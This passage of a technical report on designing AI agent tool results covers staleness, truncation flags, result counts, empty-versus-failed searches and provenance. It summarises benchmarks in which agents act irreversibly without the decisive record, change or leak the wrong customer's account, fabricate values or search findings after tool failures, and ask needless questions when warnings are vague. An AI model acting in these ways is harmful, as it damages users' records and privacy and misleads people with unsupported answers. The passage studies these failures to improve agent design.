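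To study the second option, Merimi and colleagues generated fictional decisions and streams of notices. In one case, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. A notice published at 18:40 announces a power cut from 19:50 at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. Software selects which notices to show the model, which can then keep or change its choice before a deadline.

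Without later notices, accuracy was between 36% and 50%, depending on the set of decisions. The software kept every original choice when no news arrived, so these figures are the shares of original choices that remained right. The models' responses to notices are more informative. In a set of 128 decisions, the models switched in at least 90.6% of cases after receiving a notice that required it.

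But some models switched whether or not they needed to. Three models received only the relevant notices for 64 decisions that should have stood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of them, Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. In 16 of these decisions, a disruption had ended before the user's activity began, and both Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned the original choice every time. They kept it more often when the news was harmless.

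These two models clearly saw the notices but did not account for when the disruption applied, although the notices stated the times and the prompt told the models to ignore changes that would not be in effect during the activity. The test can't show whether they overlooked the times or compared them wrongly. On a separate set of 75 decisions, a program that removed notices about disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. It corrected six decisions and introduced one error, a difference that could be due to chance.

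### Results on newer models

For those 75 decisions, Merimi and colleagues gave models either all the relevant notices or every notice published while a decision was open, about 128 per decision on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors in either condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% in both. The stronger models can therefore compare times accurately when instructed to. TicToc is harder in this respect because the user's last message doesn't indicate that time matters.

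*Words to World* (2026) tested newer models on 15 timed tasks in a simulated home, where agents had to schedule actions while conditions changed. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol each did in 8. These tasks measure planning, not whether an agent reacts to an old tool result. TicToc and ContractBench do not cover Opus 5 or Astra, so the low scores reported in those benchmarks may not apply to current models.

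Designers can test their own agents directly. *ChurnBench* (2026) separates errors caused by old data from other mistakes by comparing a wrong answer with the truth at two times. Suppose the stock was 40 when the service read the source at 06:10, and is 25 when the agent answers at 15:10. An agent that reports 40 has made a freshness error, because its answer was right at 06:10. An agent that reports 55 has made a reasoning error, because its answer was wrong at both times.

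To find the cause of the freshness errors, a designer could run the same task with four versions of the result: no time field, a timestamp, the age in words, and an explicit `stale_on_return: true`. If the agent does better with the stated age than with the timestamp, that would suggest it had trouble calculating the age. If the agent mentions the flag and still promises the units, the problem is in how it acts on the information, and a clearer field is unlikely to fix it.

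## Result counts, truncation flags and page cursors

The stock figure of 40 was old, and it was also incomplete because one of the three warehouses had not responded. In their audit of scientific tools, Singh and colleagues found 28 problems with completeness, more than with any other quality of a result. A partial result is hard to notice because everything in it can be correct.

### What each completeness field shows

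Suppose the agent now wants to know how many units of B-114 the company has promised to other customers. It calls `find_orders(part="B-114")`, which searches the order books of the three warehouses. A result with a full set of completeness fields might look like this:

```
{
  "returned": 50,
  "limit": 50,
  "total_matches": 132,
  "total_type": "exact",
  "has_more": true,
  "next_cursor": "k7Qx50",
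  "sources_asked": 3,
  "sources_answered": 2,
  "not_answered": ["north"],
  "orders": [ ... ]
}
```

| Field | What a reader can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `returned` | How many orders the tool sent. If fewer are visible, later software cut the list. | Whether other orders exist |
| `limit` | If `returned` is below the limit, the limit did not cut the list. | Whether a list exactly as long as the limit is complete |
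| `total_matches` | How many orders are missing from this page | What the missing orders contain |
| `has_more` | Whether any orders are missing from this page | How many |
| `next_cursor` | How to request the next page | How many pages remain |
| Coverage (`sources_answered` over `sources_asked`) | Whether whole sources are missing | How much data they hold |

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion if they combine these fields carelessly. The total of 132 covers only the two warehouses that answered. On the last page, `has_more` would be `false` even though the northern warehouse's orders would still be missing.

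A result with a coverage of 2/3 may include much less than two-thirds of the stock, since the missing warehouse might hold most of it. What the agent can conclude depends on the question. If the 40 units were a fresh count from two warehouses, the true total would be at least 40, because no warehouse holds a negative number of parts. The agent could safely promise 30 units but couldn't safely refuse an order for 60. An average over two warehouses, however, isn't a lower bound on the average over all three.

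A database can count every match, while a large search service may stop counting at a threshold or estimate the total. An agent can tell from an estimate of 12,000 that its query is too broad, but it needs an exact count to conclude that only one customer has a certain name. The result should therefore label its total as exact, a minimum or an estimate.

A cursor is a token that marks where the next page starts. Some tools use a numerical offset instead, such as "start at item 51". If someone deletes an item from the first page before the agent requests the second, every later item moves up one place and the agent misses one. A cursor tied to the last item on the page avoids this.

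Designers can also state a limit in the tool's description, for example "returns at most 50 orders". But the description is the same for every call, so it can't show whether a result reached the limit. The agent has to remember the limit and compare it with the length of the list.

Many tools leave out these fields even when the underlying service supplies them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 418 lookup tools. Among those from agent toolkits and Model Context Protocol servers, 211 capped their results, and 85 of these gave no sign that more records might exist. For 73 of the 85, the underlying API had returned such a sign, but the wrapper dropped it. The wrapper for Stripe's customer list, for instance, discards `has_more`. The researchers picked the toolkits by hand and had a language model label the code, so the survey shows how the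 information gets lost but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Why a careful agent cannot make up for a missing count

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that are about to do something irreversible. In their running example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request assumes only one reservation fits that description. Under their standard, the agent may cancel if it has seen that only one fits or if the user has settled which one to cancel. If the cancellation can be undone, the agent may also go ahead and tell the user about the doubt in time to undo it.

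Now suppose the search tool always returns only the first match. An agent then sees one reservation whether one exists or two. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on what any agent can do in this position:

```
w1, w2   two situations with the same request, instructions and tools,
         for example one matching reservation and two
π        the agent's policy: its model, prompt and any added checks
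α_w(π)   the probability, in situation w, that the agent's first step
         other than reading is the action, not a question
TV       the largest difference in probability that the two situations
         give to any set of transcripts up to that step

|α_w1(π) - α_w2(π)| <= TV
```

The proof goes through the agent's steps in order. The agent starts from the same text in both situations, so it chooses its first step with the same probabilities. If every permitted lookup also returns results with the same probabilities, any given text is equally likely in both situations after that step, and the same holds after each later step. `TV` is then zero, so the agent is as likely to cancel without asking when there is one reservation as when there are two.

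The same reasoning applies to safeguards that rely on the transcript, such as a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews each action. They lower the rate of acting by the same amount in both situations, so they can prevent wrong cancellations only by causing equally many needless questions when there is just one reservation. This may be why Kaynar and colleagues' instruction to report missing data didn't help when nothing marked the data as partial.

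The bound is weaker when the lookups differ, for example if record numbers suggest a second booking. We also can't predict from the bound whether an agent will use such a clue, so that has to be tested experimentally.

### Omitted, possible, counted or listed

The researchers wrote 16 tasks across 14 domains, such as travel and file storage. Each gave the agent a search tool, a tool for reading a record by its number, and one irreversible action. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. They tested 36 earlier models from many vendors and three of the newest ones, usually with 80 runs per model and condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents took the action:

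| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit in the tool description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with `total_matches: 2` and `has_more: true` | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
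| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents acted about as often when the search hid a second record as when no second record existed, as the bound predicts. For earlier agents, showing a count lowered how often they acted by 25 points, and showing the full list lowered it by 60.

Earlier agents had generally noticed the count. When the researchers asked separately how many reservations matched, most of these agents correctly answered two. Several models mentioned the count in their reasoning in at least 85% of the runs in which they went on to act. Like the agent that called a population figure "current" while giving its date as 2011, these agents read the field but didn't change their behaviour.

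A full list shows the agent both records, whereas with a count it must make another call to see the second. Earlier agents made that call in 855 of 2,880 runs and then took the action in 8.4% of them, compared with 73.9% of the runs in which they hadn't looked. The agents chose whether to look, so part of this difference may reflect their general caution. Better evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at three reasoning settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. When only one record matched, it still acted in at least 96% of runs.

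When the result included a count, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second record in every run and never took the action, so a count worked as well as a list for these models.

The note that other records may match led the three newest models to ask users needless questions. It appeared whether or not a second record existed, so agents couldn't use it to tell the two cases apart. When only one record matched, the models acted in only 4 to 13% of runs with the note and mostly asked the user a question instead. With an exact count, they acted whenever the count was one.

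One line in the system prompt told agents not to choose for the user if a description fitted several records. With that line, the earlier agents acted after a count 9% of the time, down from 54%. But 16 of the 36 then acted in a quarter of runs or fewer even when the search listed the only matching record. Only seven clearly became cautious about two matching records while still acting on one.

A count was much more effective when it contradicted something the user had said about the record. In another set of tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it was empty, while the folder's record showed `item_count: 1`. Twenty-seven earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true acted on a false claim 28% of the time when the record gave a count and 29% when it listed the item. Without the user's claim, they acted 67% and 69% of the time, though deleting a non-empty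 folder isn't necessarily a mistake if nobody has said it is empty.

In the reservation tasks, by contrast, agents that saw a count of two were more likely to act if the request said "There is only one". The rate rose from 65% to 78% among 18 agents that reliably acted on a single record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a user's claim against the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless they can see those records. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differed in several ways. Moving the count from the search result to the record hardly changed the rate.

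The experiment used pages of one record, which is unusual. Of the 85 toolkit and protocol tools that truncated results without indicating it, 79 returned at least ten records, so two people with the same name would normally both appear. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned just the first match for a value that several records can share.

### Checking a detail on the server

One of those four tools is in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Its shop lookup takes a name and zip code and returns the first customer who matches. The original tasks can't reveal the problem, because no two customers in the data share both details. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a namesake with the same zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on several versions of the lookup. In the runs below, the simulated user knew their own street address:

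| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no namesake | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with partly masked addresses | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The middle three rows average two versions of the data, one with the namesake stored first and one with it stored second. The first-match lookup caused harm only in the version with the namesake first, where agents changed the wrong account in 25.8% of conversations.

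Listing every match was safer, but agents often opened both profiles to tell them apart and then repeated the other customer's details. Masking the house numbers prevented most of these leaks. However, in 64% of the conversations where this could happen, agents then read out the other customer's street name when they asked the user to choose.

When several accounts match, the street check returns an error instead of an account. The error gives the number of matches and the name of the missing parameter, `street_address`. The agent asks the user for the street and calls the tool again, and the server returns an account only if the street matches. The design guarantees both zeros when the user is truthful and knows the street, so the informative result is that agents completed as many tasks as they did without a namesake. The test can't show how much of the benefit comes from naming the missing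 detail and how much from withholding the records. Anyone who knows a customer's street can pass the check, so it doesn't replace authentication.

Warnings did much less in this setting. With the original users and the namesake listed first, agents changed the wrong account without raising any doubt in 211 of 1,131 conversations. The count was 178 with a note that others might match, and 216 with the limit stated in the tool description. Returning all matches reduced it to 19.

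Even Opus 5.5 and Sol, which had mostly stopped when they saw the same kind of note in the reservation tasks, still changed the wrong account here. With the note, Opus 5.5 did so in 9 of 40 conversations and Sol in 5 of 40, compared with 11 and 7 without it. A likely reason is that tau-bench's policy accepts a name and zip code as proof of identity. When the researchers amended the policy to reject an uncertain match, the two models stopped making wrong changes. But in tasks where no other customer had the same name, the note and the amended policy together cut the two models' completions from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

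### What agents do after a cut

Coding agents often get long results, such as file searches with hundreds of matches. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that sits between coding agents and services such as project trackers, and shortens long responses to fit a token budget. They found no case of an agent using a cursor to request the second part of a response. The finding comes from one deployment, and they had no outside data to confirm it. The paper doesn't describe what notice, if any, the agents saw where a response ended.

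If agents read only the first part of a result, what that part contains matters a great deal. Petrova and colleagues gave five models a software issue and a list of files that included the right one, and asked which file to change. Sorting the list by keywords put the right file at the top in 70 to 72% of tasks, compared with 50% for the usual order. Each model's accuracy rose or fell by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant. They conclude that the right file has to be in the first part but needn't be at the top. However, they told the models in the prompt to ignore the order, so the experiment was unlikely to find an effect of position.

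*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined what agents did immediately after a harness cut a tool result, using 600 published runs by two open-weight models in two coding harnesses. Of 56,164 tool results, 518 contained a marker showing that they had been cut, and 468 of those markers came with advice, such as using a search command to narrow the request. In the next step, agents never repeated the identical command. They narrowed their request 76.9% of the time after a marker with advice and 44.0% of the time after one without.

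The advice probably helped, but nobody assigned it at random, and the two kinds of marker may have followed different commands. Only 50 markers were bare. Kumar and Pandey didn't check whether the narrower requests recovered the missing content.

In WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks, many search tools return at most five results, and this limit appears only in the tool descriptions. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) found that leading models still occasionally assumed that the five calendar events they received were the only ones, and answered from an incomplete list. Styles and Miller don't report how often this happened, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of all tasks, so it can't have made the error often.

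The five-result cap made some WorkBench tasks impossible. To assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, an agent had to count everyone's tasks, but it could see only five at a time and had no tool for listing people. A `has_more` flag would have shown the agent that its count was unreliable, but the agent still would have had no way to finish. Styles and Miller raised the cap on the task search to 200.

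### Do these findings conflict?

Petrova and colleagues' figure of zero and Kumar and Pandey's 76.9% are compatible because they measure different actions. An agent that repeats a file search with a more specific term has responded sensibly to truncation without using a cursor. In a code search, this is often better than fetching the next 50 matches, which may be no more relevant than the first 50. A narrower search wouldn't help when two reservations are under one name, because the user gave nothing else to search for.

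The title *Agents Don't Paginate* is too broad. Zhao and colleagues' earlier agents fetched the second record in about 30% of runs, and the three newest models always did. These agents had an exact total, were about to take an irreversible action, and had only one record left to fetch on the next page. The coding agents in the logs faced much longer lists and often had less at stake in any single search. The models also differed, so the data can't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

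The results agree more closely on limits that appear only in a tool description. Earlier agents ignored such a limit in the reservation tasks, and the newest models still acted in 38 to 81% of runs. The same kind of limit caused errors in WorkBench. Designers should therefore state the limit and its effect in the result itself. An exact count is better than a general warning because the count differs between complete and incomplete results.

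### A page format that shows its own limits

*STRATUM* is a design for a shared memory that coding agents can search and add to. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *STRATUM*, require every response to be "page-safe", meaning that no tool ever cuts a result silently. With illustrative names for some fields, a response might look like this:

```
{
  "page": 2,
  "total_pages": 3,
  "has_more": true,
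  "tokens_remaining": 41200,
  "hint": "Page 2/3; create() is on this page",
  "content": "..."
}
```

The page numbers show which part the agent has, and the token budget helps it decide whether it has room for another. The hint may make another call unnecessary. For example, an agent looking for the function `create()` can stop at page 2 even though `has_more` is `true`.

Sehgal and colleagues tested a prototype on eight software bugs. Agents with notes from an earlier session found the file responsible for the bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 without notes. The result supports keeping notes, but it doesn't show whether the page format helped, because both groups used the same one.

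For the order search, the format would also need coverage fields, since a result marked "page 3 of 3" could still leave out the northern warehouse. The hint could include the kind of advice Kumar and Pandey studied, such as "82 more orders; add a date range to narrow the search". The fields should come before the list, because a harness may cut off the end of a long result. In one deployment described in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), a field reached the model in only 4.7% of calls whose results were cut off.

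To avoid losing truncated output, a harness can save the full output to a file and give the model a preview and the file's location, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes. The agent still has to open the file, and a tool shouldn't depend on that step before an irreversible action. The tool can instead list all the competing records, if there are few and the agent is allowed to see them, or ask for a distinguishing detail and check it on the server.

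## Telling an empty result from a failed search

Suppose the company wants to scrap its stock of C-207, an old valve, and its rule is to scrap a part only if no open order needs it. The agent calls `find_orders(part="C-207")` and gets back `{"orders": []}`. The list could be empty for at least five reasons:

- No open order for the valve exists.
- Orders exist, but the query missed them, for example because the order books write the part as `C207`.
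- The tool doesn't search the order book that contains them.
- The agent's account has no permission to see them.
- The search failed, and the wrapper turned the error into an empty list.

Scrapping the valves is safe only if no order exists. Unlike a partial list, an empty one has no records whose details may reveal the problem.

### Closed-world and open-world reasoning

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) names two rules for interpreting what a database leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is false if nothing in the database proves it. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is false only if the database proves its opposite, and a statement with no proof either way is unknown.

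One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, a to d. Teacher a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A query for the teachers who don't teach B returns c and d under the closed-world assumption, but no one under the open-world assumption, because the database contains only facts about who does teach whom.

False statements usually far outnumber true ones, so a database can save a lot of space by storing only the true ones. For example, an airline's database lists only the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. That conclusion is safe only if the airline has left nothing out, or in Reiter's words, "There are no gaps in our knowledge."

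A complete database can still produce a misleading empty result if the tool reads only the stored rows. In Reiter's parts inventory, the supplier table lists Acme only for part p1. Under a separate rule, every supplier of a part also supplies its subparts, so Acme also supplies p3. A tool that searched only the table would find nothing for Acme and p3.

The closed-world assumption can also contradict the data. Suppose a record shows that a pallet is in either the north or the south warehouse. Neither location can be proved, so the assumption makes both false. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent Horn database, where each entry makes at most one positive claim, which rules out either-or entries like this one.

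Neither assumption suits every source. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the closed-world assumption as reasonable for a corporate database that contains every order, and the open-world assumption as more suitable for facts collected from the web. It also points out that under the open-world assumption, a database that stores only positive facts can never support the answer "no". If such a database doesn't list Marie Curie as an Australian citizen, the only permitted answer to whether she was one is "unknown".

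### When an empty list proves absence

Between these extremes, a source can be complete for some questions and not for others. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness separately for each selection condition, which is the pattern that a query looks for:

```
K       what the source contains
K*      what an ideal source would contain: everything true
        about the subject
σ       a selection condition, such as "open orders for C-207"
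σ(K)    the entries in K that match σ

K is complete for σ if   σ(K) = σ(K*)
```

With this definition, the agent can work out whether the empty list allows it to scrap the valves:

```
(1)  σ(K) ⊆ σ(K*)    every order in the source is real
(2)  σ(K) = ∅        the search found nothing
(3)  σ(K) = σ(K*)    the source is complete for σ
(4)  σ(K*) = ∅       from (2) and (3): no such order exists
```

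Without line 3, the agent knows only that the empty set is a subset of `σ(K*)`, which is true whether there are no orders or a thousand. An average completeness figure can't replace line 3, because a source that contains 95% of all orders may still lack the only one for C-207. But if the agent finds a real order, that one is enough to stop the scrapping, even if the source lacks others.

Line 3 is a coverage statement. It applies the closed-world assumption to one part of a source. In work on planning agents, this is called local closed-world information. For example, an agent that has read the whole order book of the eastern warehouse can record that it has complete information on open orders there. It can then answer questions about those orders without searching again. The record stops being reliable as soon as someone may have added an order, so it needs a timestamp.

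Someone has to check how complete the data is. According to Razniewski and colleagues, a person can record that they have entered every winner of a prize, or a program can compare the number of entries with a published total. Similarly, a company could compare the number of orders in its search index with the number in its order system. Some subjects have no clear boundary, so nobody can state that the data on them is complete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which might or might not include eating chocolate.

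### A status field

The tool can use a status field to report what it knows about an empty list. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes four values for each piece of evidence an agent needs: resolved (the lookup returned a value), empty match (it worked and found nothing), lookup error (it failed) and stale. An agent that lacks a required piece should name what is missing and either decline to decide or refer the matter to a person. An empty match or an error must not become a default such as zero. In one of Song's examples of this mistake, an agent assumes a facility has no capacity because the database timed out.

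An empty match counts as a verified negative only if the source's coverage supports it, so the status alone can't separate all five explanations for the missing orders:

| Why the list is empty | Status | What else the result needs | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order exists | `empty_match` | A coverage statement that fits the question | There is no order |
| The query missed the orders | `empty_match` | The filters that the server applied | Unknown, so correct the query |
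| The tool doesn't search that order book | `empty_match` | The order books it left out | Unknown, so search those |
| The account lacks permission | `lookup_error` | The reason, "access denied" | Unknown, so ask for access |
| The search failed | `lookup_error` | The cause, and whether a retry could help | Unknown, so retry or report it |

If the tool searched only two of the three order books, its result might look like this:

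```
{
  "status": "empty_match",
  "orders": [],
  "filters_applied": {"part": "C-207", "state": "open"},
  "complete_for": "open orders in the east and south warehouses",
  "not_searched": ["north"],
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z"
}
```

The agent can conclude that the eastern and southern warehouses have no open orders for the valve, but it can't scrap the stock yet. If a part number is misspelled, an error is better than an empty result. A server that has a list of valid part numbers can reject `C207`. The vendors' searches in Li and colleagues' tests should have rejected unknown department names in the same way.

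Song's fourth value, stale, doesn't exclude the others, because an empty list can also be nine hours old. Freshness therefore belongs in its own fields. When an account lacks permission to see some records, some services return the same empty list they return when no records exist. The wrapper then can't report that access was denied, but it can limit the coverage statement to "orders that this account may see".

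Wrappers can set the status correctly only if their developers know how each source represents an absence. Song recommends examining real records in advance to learn how a true zero, a null value, a missing row and a failed read each appear in a source. Song presents no controlled experiment that tests this method.

### Where to look before answering "no"

Some negative answers depend on several sources. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that must find out whether anyone wrote a postmortem (a report on what went wrong) for a customer complaint. If the framework's event log contains the complaint but no postmortem, the framework creates an `AbsenceRecord` that lists the systems where a postmortem would be. The agent should search these systems before it answers "no". An agent that searches only Jira, an issue tracker, may give the right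 answer without having justified it.

By default, GroundEval bases 30% of the score for such questions on the answer and 70% on the search path. A correct "no" without a valid search therefore earns at most 0.30. A program checks the path against the agent's recorded tool calls, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. In one of Flynt's case studies, the agent never retrieved the document its answer depended on. Two language models acting as judges still scored the answer 0.85 or higher, while GroundEval scored it 0.

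Flynt uses this record to grade agents after a run, but a harness could keep a similar one during the task:

```
{
  "claim": "no open order for C-207",
  "must_search": ["east", "south", "north"],
  "searched": ["east", "south"],
  "absence_supported": false
}
```

The list of places to search must be complete. If its author forgets that the web shop keeps its own queue of orders, an agent could search every place on the list and still miss an order. The author of a test controls the event log and can treat it as a complete record, but a company has to find out where all its orders are recorded.

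### What an error status changes

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model tells the user after a lookup goes wrong. Each question is about an exact value in a fictional company system, such as an account balance. The model has to call a tool, and every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying can't help. Server errors and timeouts have `status: error`, while the six other faults have `status: ok`.

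The main analysis covers 688 questions and one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger Gemini model judged an answer dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support, or gave a false reason for not answering. The table shows the percentage of dishonest answers, with 86 questions per fault:

| What the tool returned | Status | No instruction about tool output | Told to base the answer on tool output |
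|---|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| A corrupted value | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated information | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| A record without the requested field | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Nothing | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Text that stops before the value | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that dishonesty depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. The table supports a weaker claim, because the results differ in other ways too. A redacted or corrupted result has something where the answer should be, and a model that merely repeats `[REDACTED]` to the user counts as dishonest. An empty result is a better comparison with an error, since neither contains a value to repeat. With the instruction, the model was dishonest in seven of 86 answers (8.1%) after an empty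 result and in none after an error.

The tasks were also simple, each with one question and one lookup. In Kaynar and colleagues' longer tasks, an explicit notice reduced wrong answers but didn't eliminate them.

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before every answer, and listed which results count as failed. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. The instruction improved 92 answers and made one worse. When the instruction was only to check the result, with no named option for failure, the rate of dishonest answers was 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails, so a model may lack an obvious alternative to answering.

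Software can read the status line too, and at least 99.7% of the answers marked `FAILED` were honest. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. Before using the line, a designer needs to test the model on good results to find out how often it rejects them. The line also depends on visible evidence of a problem, such as a null or a placeholder, so it is unlikely to catch a partial table that looks complete.

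### Why a search tool must predict its own misses

A database can establish that no row matches a query. A search engine that ranks passages by relevance always puts some passage first, even if nothing in its index answers the question. To report that it found no answer, it has to predict from the results that none of them is useful.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, first studied what agents would do if this prediction were perfect. They took 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and ran each question with the index intact and again with the relevant articles removed. In the second case, the tool could return a refusal in place of passages. The table gives the average share of these unanswerable questions on which three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained by answering "unknown":

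| What the tool returned | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4 |
| The usual passages after a warning of low confidence | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| Only the token `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5 |
| The token and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7 |
| The token, the explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Telling the models in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence raised abstention to only 32.3%, probably because they could still see passages and take an answer from them.

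These averages combine very different results. On one of the two question sets, Haiku abstained in 34.2% of cases with the explanation and 69.6% with the added advice, while Qwen3-32B abstained almost every time with either.

The empty list did about as well as the token, but "unknown" was the right answer in both cases. None of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so the models had no chance to treat an empty list as proof of absence, a mistake agents made in some of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios.

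Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the refusal. With the explanation, their average abstention rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Without a supporting passage, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on 35 to 47%, depending on the model and question set. The scoring counts some correct answers as wrong, so the actual error rates are probably lower. The system prompt worked better than the refusal for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%. The finding may not apply to private data, such as a company's current orders, which no model has memorised.

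Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, abstained in under 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

A real tool doesn't know which questions are unanswerable. Chandradevan and colleagues built several detectors, including a quick one that uses statistics of the ranking scores and a slower one in which a language model judges each passage. With Qwen3-8B on the first question set, they performed as follows:

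| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstained when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Ranking scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Language-model judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 53.7% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |

Qwen3-8B followed most refusals, so better detection would help it more than better wording. But lowering the threshold for a refusal also produces more false refusals, which soon outnumber correct ones if most questions have answers. If 10 out of 100 questions were unanswerable, the judge would refuse about 6 of them at these rates, along with about 26 of the 90 answerable ones. The score-based detector would refuse about 2 unanswerable questions and 5 answerable ones.

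A false refusal doesn't always lose a correct answer. With the judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%, perhaps because many of the rejected searches hadn't found the right passage. Haiku's accuracy fell more on the second question set, from 54.0% to 45.3%. The judge wrongly refused at least one search in 51.7% of the answerable questions in that set.

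### Acting without the decisive record

Acting without enough evidence has more direct effects than misleading a user with an unsupported answer. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as refunding a charge, in which an agent must establish certain facts before it acts. In 43 of these tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and left the request and the tools unchanged. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 tasks.

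In 65 of the 66 runs in which the agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record. On average, agents called that tool more often than when the record was available. The logs don't establish that an agent had seen the record was missing before it acted.

Lin and colleagues then varied the rest of the context while the record stayed unavailable. The table shows how many of the 43 tasks ended in an action:

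| Context | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool results collected for the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester claims to have checked the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning had no clear effect, and collecting the results had a clear effect only for Qwen. The requester's claim that the record was satisfactory made all three agents much more cautious. Lin and colleagues think the agents reacted to the conflict between this claim and the missing record. The tool's responses stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer status would have stopped more actions.

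In another test, agents had to choose whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. A decisive record was missing in 33 of the 99 cases, which made "defer" the right choice. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, made five errors across the 99 cases after looking up the evidence itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, made six, so each deferred correctly in at least 27 of the 33 cases. Like the status line in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the "defer" option gave the agents a named alternative to going ahead. But these models are also stronger than the three that acted without the record, so the option may not fully explain their accuracy.

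Checking whether an agent finished its task won't reveal these errors. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests in which required lookups fail during simulated airline bookings. Agents that tried to recover could complete the task and still change records without a successful lookup to justify it.

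## Provenance records and checksums

A count, a timestamp or a status field describes a finished tool result but doesn't show where the 40 units came from, which program added them up, or whether another program changed the number. The first version of the stock result had one field for this, `"source": "inventory cache"`. A fuller provenance record lets a reader trace the figure back step by step, and digests and signatures let software check that nobody altered it.

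### The stock figure as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, represents the history of data as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with fixed aspects, in Dublin Core's summary, and an activity takes place over time and acts on entities. An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity, so the term covers the inventory service as well as AI agents.

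Because an entity's aspects are fixed, the eastern warehouse's count at 06:10 and its count at 15:10 are two entities, even if the number is the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) maps the standard's relations onto a tool call. Applied to the stock figure, and assuming that the northern warehouse was the one that timed out, the mapping gives this record:

```
add_counts    used               east_count, south_count
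add_counts    wasAssociatedWith  inventory_service
cached_sum    wasGeneratedBy     add_counts      (06:10)
cached_sum    wasDerivedFrom     east_count, south_count

wrapper_call  used               cached_sum
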